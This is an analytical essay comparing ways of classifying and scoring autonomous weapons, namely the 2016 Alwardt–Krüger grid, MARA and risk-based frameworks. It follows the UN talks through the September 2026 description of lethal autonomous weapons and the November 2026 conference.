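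| Single boat using CARACaS | 66 | 38.8% |
| Phalanx | 61 | 35.9% |
| Anti-personnel mine | 42 | 24.7% |

One table in the MARA paper gives the mine 27.71%, but this is a misprint, since 42 divided by 170 is 24.7%.

Dickow and colleagues tentatively suggest looking more closely at whether to regulate any weapon that scores 50% or more. They call this threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary". Only the UCLASS and the two versions of the robot insect reach it, and none of these was in service. The authors find this plausible because most people agreed that LAWS did not yet exist.

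That is weak support for the threshold, because it assumes the common view was correct. The Harpy had existed since the 1990s, and in MARA's own scoring, people can only abort its whole mission. Yet it scores below the threshold and below the Eurofighter, which has a pilot on board. The Eurofighter ranks so high largely because of its range, speed, weapons, sensors and communication links. Dickow and colleagues included it as a test case and don't consider its score significant, but it shows how much military capability can outweigh autonomy in the total.

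The Eurofighter also shows that a small scoring change can bring a weapon to the threshold. It has 83 points, two short of 85, which is half the maximum of 170. (The paper gives 90, which would be half the maximum for fifteen factors.) Dickow and colleagues score the Eurofighter 1 for human control, meaning fully piloted, although they remark that assistance technology puts most modern weapons at 2 or higher. Because this factor counts double, changing the 1 to a 2 would bring the aircraft to exactly 50%.

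Alwardt and Krüger acknowledge such weaknesses. Many of the values are estimates because armed forces keep the real ones secret, and giving every factor a ten-point scale builds in a judgment about its importance. Eleven systems are too few for firm conclusions. They offer MARA mainly as a framework that others can fill with better data, and insist that any final threshold is a political choice that numbers cannot replace.

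### Why the mine ranks last

The mine has the lowest MARA score. Dickow and colleagues note that many states have banned it and warn that a low score does not mean it is harmless. Of its 42 points, 20 come from the complete lack of human control, which counts double, and 10 from its endurance. It scores almost nothing on the other criteria because it cannot move, has one simple sensor and kills at very short range.

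Giving autonomy more weight would not change this much. Each increase of 1 in n adds 12 points to the mine's score and 13 to the Phalanx's, so the mine would score lower than the Phalanx however large n became. It would score higher than the Reaper only if n exceeded 7.

The deeper reason is that the two methods treat intelligence in opposite ways. The mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, so in MARA it gets the minimum score for abstraction of mission goals, which keeps its risk score down. In Alwardt and Krüger's example, the same inability is part of what makes a weapon problematic among civilians.

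Each treatment suits a different kind of risk. Dickow and colleagues define risk mainly by how little human control remains and by the weapon's military potential, which affects international security and stability. A long-range combat drone can affect the balance between states far more than a single mine can. MARA is therefore better suited to a government worried about an arms race than to one worried about mines harming civilians.

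MARA also has no factor for the complexity of the place of use, so the mine scores 42 whether it is behind a fence or under the village path. "Interaction with the environment" rates the machine's own ability to navigate, and "exposition" concerns hackers rather than bystanders. The 2016 space can be used to flag the relocated mine, but it has no threshold for less obvious cases. MARA has a threshold, but moving the mine cannot bring it any closer.

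The two methods' ratings of the Phalanx are closer than they look. It scores 9 out of 10 on MARA's scale and 3 out of 4, for supervision, on Alwardt and Krüger's, and both scores are one step short of "no control". But MARA separates an operator who can veto an attack, at 8, from one who can only abort the whole mission, at 9, while Alwardt and Krüger put both in the same step. MARA's scale is more useful here, because an operator who can only switch the gun off cannot stop one bad shot and still allow the next good one.

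A risk assessment can include both the weapon and its surroundings. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, adapts a framework from climate research that considers the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what measures reduce the danger. Autonomy, range and payload belong to the hazard, much as in MARA, but civilians near the area of operation count as exposure. Moving the mine to the village would therefore raise its risk, and adding a remote off switch would lower it.

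Blanchard and colleagues then combine the severity of possible harm with its likelihood, and trust a low estimate of likelihood less when the evidence for it is weak. The same caution would matter for MARA's scores, many of which rest on guesses about secret equipment. Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers on the principles of the law of war, partly because people may see such numbers as arbitrary. They think armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations should decide through deliberation how much risk is acceptable.

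## How the paper was received and what happened to the search for a definition

The clearest later use of *Autonomy of Weapon Systems* is by Alwardt himself. In *Internationale Rüstungskontrollbemühungen zu autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), he and Johanna Polle, then a researcher at IFSH, reviewed the first four years of the UN talks and asked why arms control was making so little headway. They cited the 2016 paper once, together with MARA, as an example of what governments might do if they never agree on a definition. The citation shows how Alwardt thought the paper could be used two years later, but it reveals little about how other people received it because he was citing his own work.

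### A fallback if no definition comes

In 2016 Alwardt and Krüger treated a common understanding of autonomy as a prerequisite for any agreement. Alwardt and Polle still considered a definition an essential basis for regulation, but thought it increasingly uncertain that states would agree on one. They also noticed that official strategy papers used "autonomous weapon system" more and more cautiously or avoided it, possibly because much of the public rejects "killer robots".

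If a sharp definition proves impossible, Alwardt and Polle suggest sorting weapons by technological capabilities, intended environment and the remaining possibilities for human control. These are the 2016 paper's three dimensions, slightly changed. "System intelligence" has become the broader "technological capabilities". The word "intended", which described human control on the 2016 scale, now describes the environment, and "remaining" control sounds closer to the actual control that MARA rates. Alwardt and Polle call the result a "relative" classification and expect it to accommodate change better than a universal definition, because it would depend on what a weapon can really do and how that interacts with the conditions of its use.

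Their own article contains two reasons for doubt. They point out that a software change could turn a partly autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and that only an inspection of the source code would prove it. A drone could therefore move from step 2 to step 4 on the control scale without looking any different. They also concede that nobody knows how to measure what each component, such as the software or the sensors, contributes to a weapon's overall abilities. The 2016 intelligence scale requires such a judgment because it combines sensing and processing in one number.

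The fallback classification might be no easier to negotiate, because governments that cannot agree on where autonomy begins would have to agree on three scales and on how to score each weapon. But a single government could use the scales without anyone else's consent, for example in the legal reviews of new weapons that many states must carry out under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The classification seems better suited to use by one government than to a treaty between rivals who will not show each other their code.

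By 2021 Alwardt had moved further from the search for a definition. Alwardt and Niklas Schörnig, another of MARA's authors, argued that security risks arise however autonomy is defined and whether or not the weapon is lethal. If one state's weapons react faster, its rivals feel pressure to automate too, which can start an arms race. In a crisis, commanders may have no time to check a computer's picture of events before acting on it.

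Alwardt and Schörnig therefore wanted arms control to slow military decisions down. Their model was storing nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, which gives leaders the extra time it takes to put the two together. They expected slower decisions to lead to human control. They were less hopeful about requiring "meaningful human control" directly, because states would then have to define "meaningful" instead of "autonomy".

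Alwardt and Schörnig also proposed a list of permitted uses, such as guarding a perimeter on a clearly defined battlefield or fighting other uncrewed aircraft, and a ban on use in cities and other highly dynamic surroundings. This again takes the environment into account, but as a rule about where armies may use a weapon rather than as a score. Their argument gives states a reason to negotiate before they agree on what autonomy is, but a treaty would still need a definition to establish which weapons the list covers. They also admitted that nobody had solved the problem of verifying software.

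### Describing functions instead

Other participants in the debate tried to make the definition much simpler. The US Defense Department had done so in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Alwardt and Polle quote its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The test is whether a person still has to do anything while the machine performs these two functions, regardless of the environment or the machine's intelligence.

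The April 2016 meeting in Geneva, two months after Alwardt and Krüger's paper, included a panel on a working definition. There the law professor Chris Jenks called full autonomy a distraction and urged states to concentrate on the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote *Key elements of meaningful human control* for the same meeting. He started from what people need to control an attack: predictable technology, accurate information about the target area, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability for the result. None of these requires distinguishing automatic from autonomous machines. Frank Sauer applies the same approach to mines, asking whether a mine selects its target, and holds that the amount of human control a weapon needs varies with the circumstances.

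Alwardt and Krüger's grid gives the Phalanx gun a different name at sea than above a town. The functional approach treats it as the same kind of weapon in both places, because once someone switches it on, it can find an incoming object and fire. Governments can then discuss how closely an operator must watch the gun in each place, which is the question they have to answer.

But this approach relies on the word "select", which is also unclear. The political scientist Heather Roff told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of technology, that it is uncertain what the word means in the US definition and whether it differs from "detect". Suppose a ship's officer sets a gun to fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed. The officer has chosen a class of targets, and the gun picks the individual object. Whether the gun has "selected" a target depends on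 which of these choices the word refers to. Sauer and the ICRC disagree about the simplest mines for much the same reason. The dispute over "autonomous" has partly become a dispute over "select", although the meaning of "select" is narrower and easier for a treaty to settle.

A general duty to keep human control over every attack could apply to all weapons, but more specific duties need a defined category. For example, a rule that a weapon must switch itself off after a set time has no effect until lawyers know which weapons it covers. The ICRC (2026) made this point in August 2026, when it called the UN draft's description of LAWS the foundation for all the later provisions and warned states not to narrow it. But states can specify which weapons a treaty regulates without settling when automation becomes autonomy.

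### The UN formula of September 2026

States took ten more years to agree on such a description. According to Alwardt and Polle, states did agree at the 2016 talks that they are responsible for the lawful use of their weapons, and that appropriate human involvement in decisions to use lethal force is fundamental. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the CCW's members replaced the informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts later that year. In 2015 states had seemed to agree on rejecting weapons that decide without human intervention to use force against people, but at later meetings that position no longer had general support.

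In 2023, states told the group to draft elements of an "instrument", a deliberately neutral word for a text that might or might not be legally binding. The Dutch chair proposed a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reports that delegates were still debating both the description of LAWS and the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in September 2025. At that session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of supporters above 70.

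On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the new description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills someone, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

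The wording differs in important ways from the draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which described a "functionally integrated" combination. Under that draft, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the older wording the station is not part of the weapon. The chair maintained that the new phrase, "operating together", means the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, nobody may be able to say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon.

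The description itself now also includes loss of life. The December draft contained a separate note that a system still qualified if armed forces could also use it merely to injure people or damage objects. It is less clear how the new wording applies to weapons designed to destroy equipment. The Phalanx gun would probably qualify, because the description depends on what a system can do. The gun normally fires at missiles with nobody on board, but it also defends ships against aircraft, so it can attack a target in a way that kills.

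### What became of the three dimensions

The September description covers much less than Alwardt and Krüger's three scales. Some of what it omits appears in the December draft, among the rules on how states may use LAWS.

| Dimension in 2016 | September 2026 description of LAWS | Rules in the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human control, 4 steps | One condition: no intervention by a human operating the system | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"; a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself |
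| Environment, 4 steps | Absent | Limits on the area of operation and a defined perimeter |
| System intelligence, 7 steps | Only the ability to identify, select and engage a target | Testing in realistic conditions; no significant change to the mission through machine learning without human intervention |

Human control is the only dimension that clearly remains in the description, but as a yes-or-no test instead of a scale. A gun with a human supervisor and one without can both attack without intervention, so both qualify. Alwardt and Krüger carefully distinguished these cases, but in the UN texts the difference matters only later, when states decide whether the control is sufficient.

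The UN description also depends on what a system can do, while the 2016 scale was based on the control the system's designers intended. Alwardt and Krüger would presumably give South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot a score of 2 when soldiers decide whether to fire and 4 when it runs unattended in its automatic mode. Because the robot can attack by itself, it appears to meet the UN description even while a soldier is making every decision. An army therefore could not escape the description by promising to leave the automatic mode off, but the description could also cover many weapons that people closely control in practice.

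The December draft also resolves the 2016 control scale's difficulty with actions coded in advance. Under the draft, a weapon can still be a LAWS if a person has set the parameters of its targets, as when an officer tells a gun to fire at fast objects. A missile aimed at one particular building would presumably not be a LAWS, since a person has selected the target itself rather than described a type of target.

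The environment now affects what a weapon's owner may do with it, but no longer how the weapon is classified. This seems better than the grid's arrangement, because officials who buy a weapon need to know which rules apply to it before anyone decides where to send it, while commanders need rules that take account of where it is used.

The draft also includes limits that the three coordinates don't cover. Under it, states should restrict the types of target, the duration of the operation and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and should use LAWS only against military objects. A time limit addresses the case of the mine that stays active after its fence is gone, but it might not apply to such a mine, because the draft allows certain types of system to be excluded later and the CCW already has a separate protocol on mines.

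The draft almost completely drops system intelligence as a criterion. A crude robot counts the same as one that can assess a street as well as a soldier can, provided that each can identify, select and engage a target. Learning is the only feature from the top of the 2016 scale that the draft singles out, and it is treated as a danger to be contained. Greater ability does not exempt a weapon from any rule, but it matters indirectly because the people responsible must be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, which may be harder with a more complex machine.

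These parallels are not evidence that the paper influenced the negotiators. The rolling text cites no academic work, and experts in Geneva were already linking autonomy to both control and environment in 2014.

### A definition without a treaty

The American definition has followed a similar course to the UN one but is now under review. The Defense Department updated its directive in January 2023, and Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the core remained unchanged. The test is still whether an activated weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Unlike the UN description, it does not require the weapon to kill anyone, so a system that only destroys empty radar stations could qualify.

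On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the definition count a whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would deliberately adopt the broad reading that Sari thinks the UN wording may allow by accident. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more limited update. Alwardt and Krüger assumed they were scoring one machine at a time, so a network with sensors over a town and a launcher in a desert has no obvious position on their environment scale.

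At the UN, the agreed description did not lead to negotiations on a treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the September report a sufficient basis for negotiations, although the report did not reflect all the experts' progress. The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate. Løvold, who favours new law, describes the conference in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days. In the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

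The conference removed both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This wording leaves the instrument's legal status open, and the consensus rule lets any member veto it. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate for a binding ban.

In 2016 Alwardt and Krüger expected that a shared understanding of autonomy would make agreement possible. The expert group adopted a description by consensus eleven weeks before the November conference ended, but the dispute in Geneva was mainly about whether to make binding rules at all. Some of that consensus may be shallow, since Russia, the United States and the states that want a ban could each read "operating together" differently. Even so, a sharper definition would hardly have changed Russia's answer. Alwardt and Schörnig came closer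 to identifying the difficulty in 2021, when they argued that militarily advanced states would accept limits only if they thought the limits served their own security.
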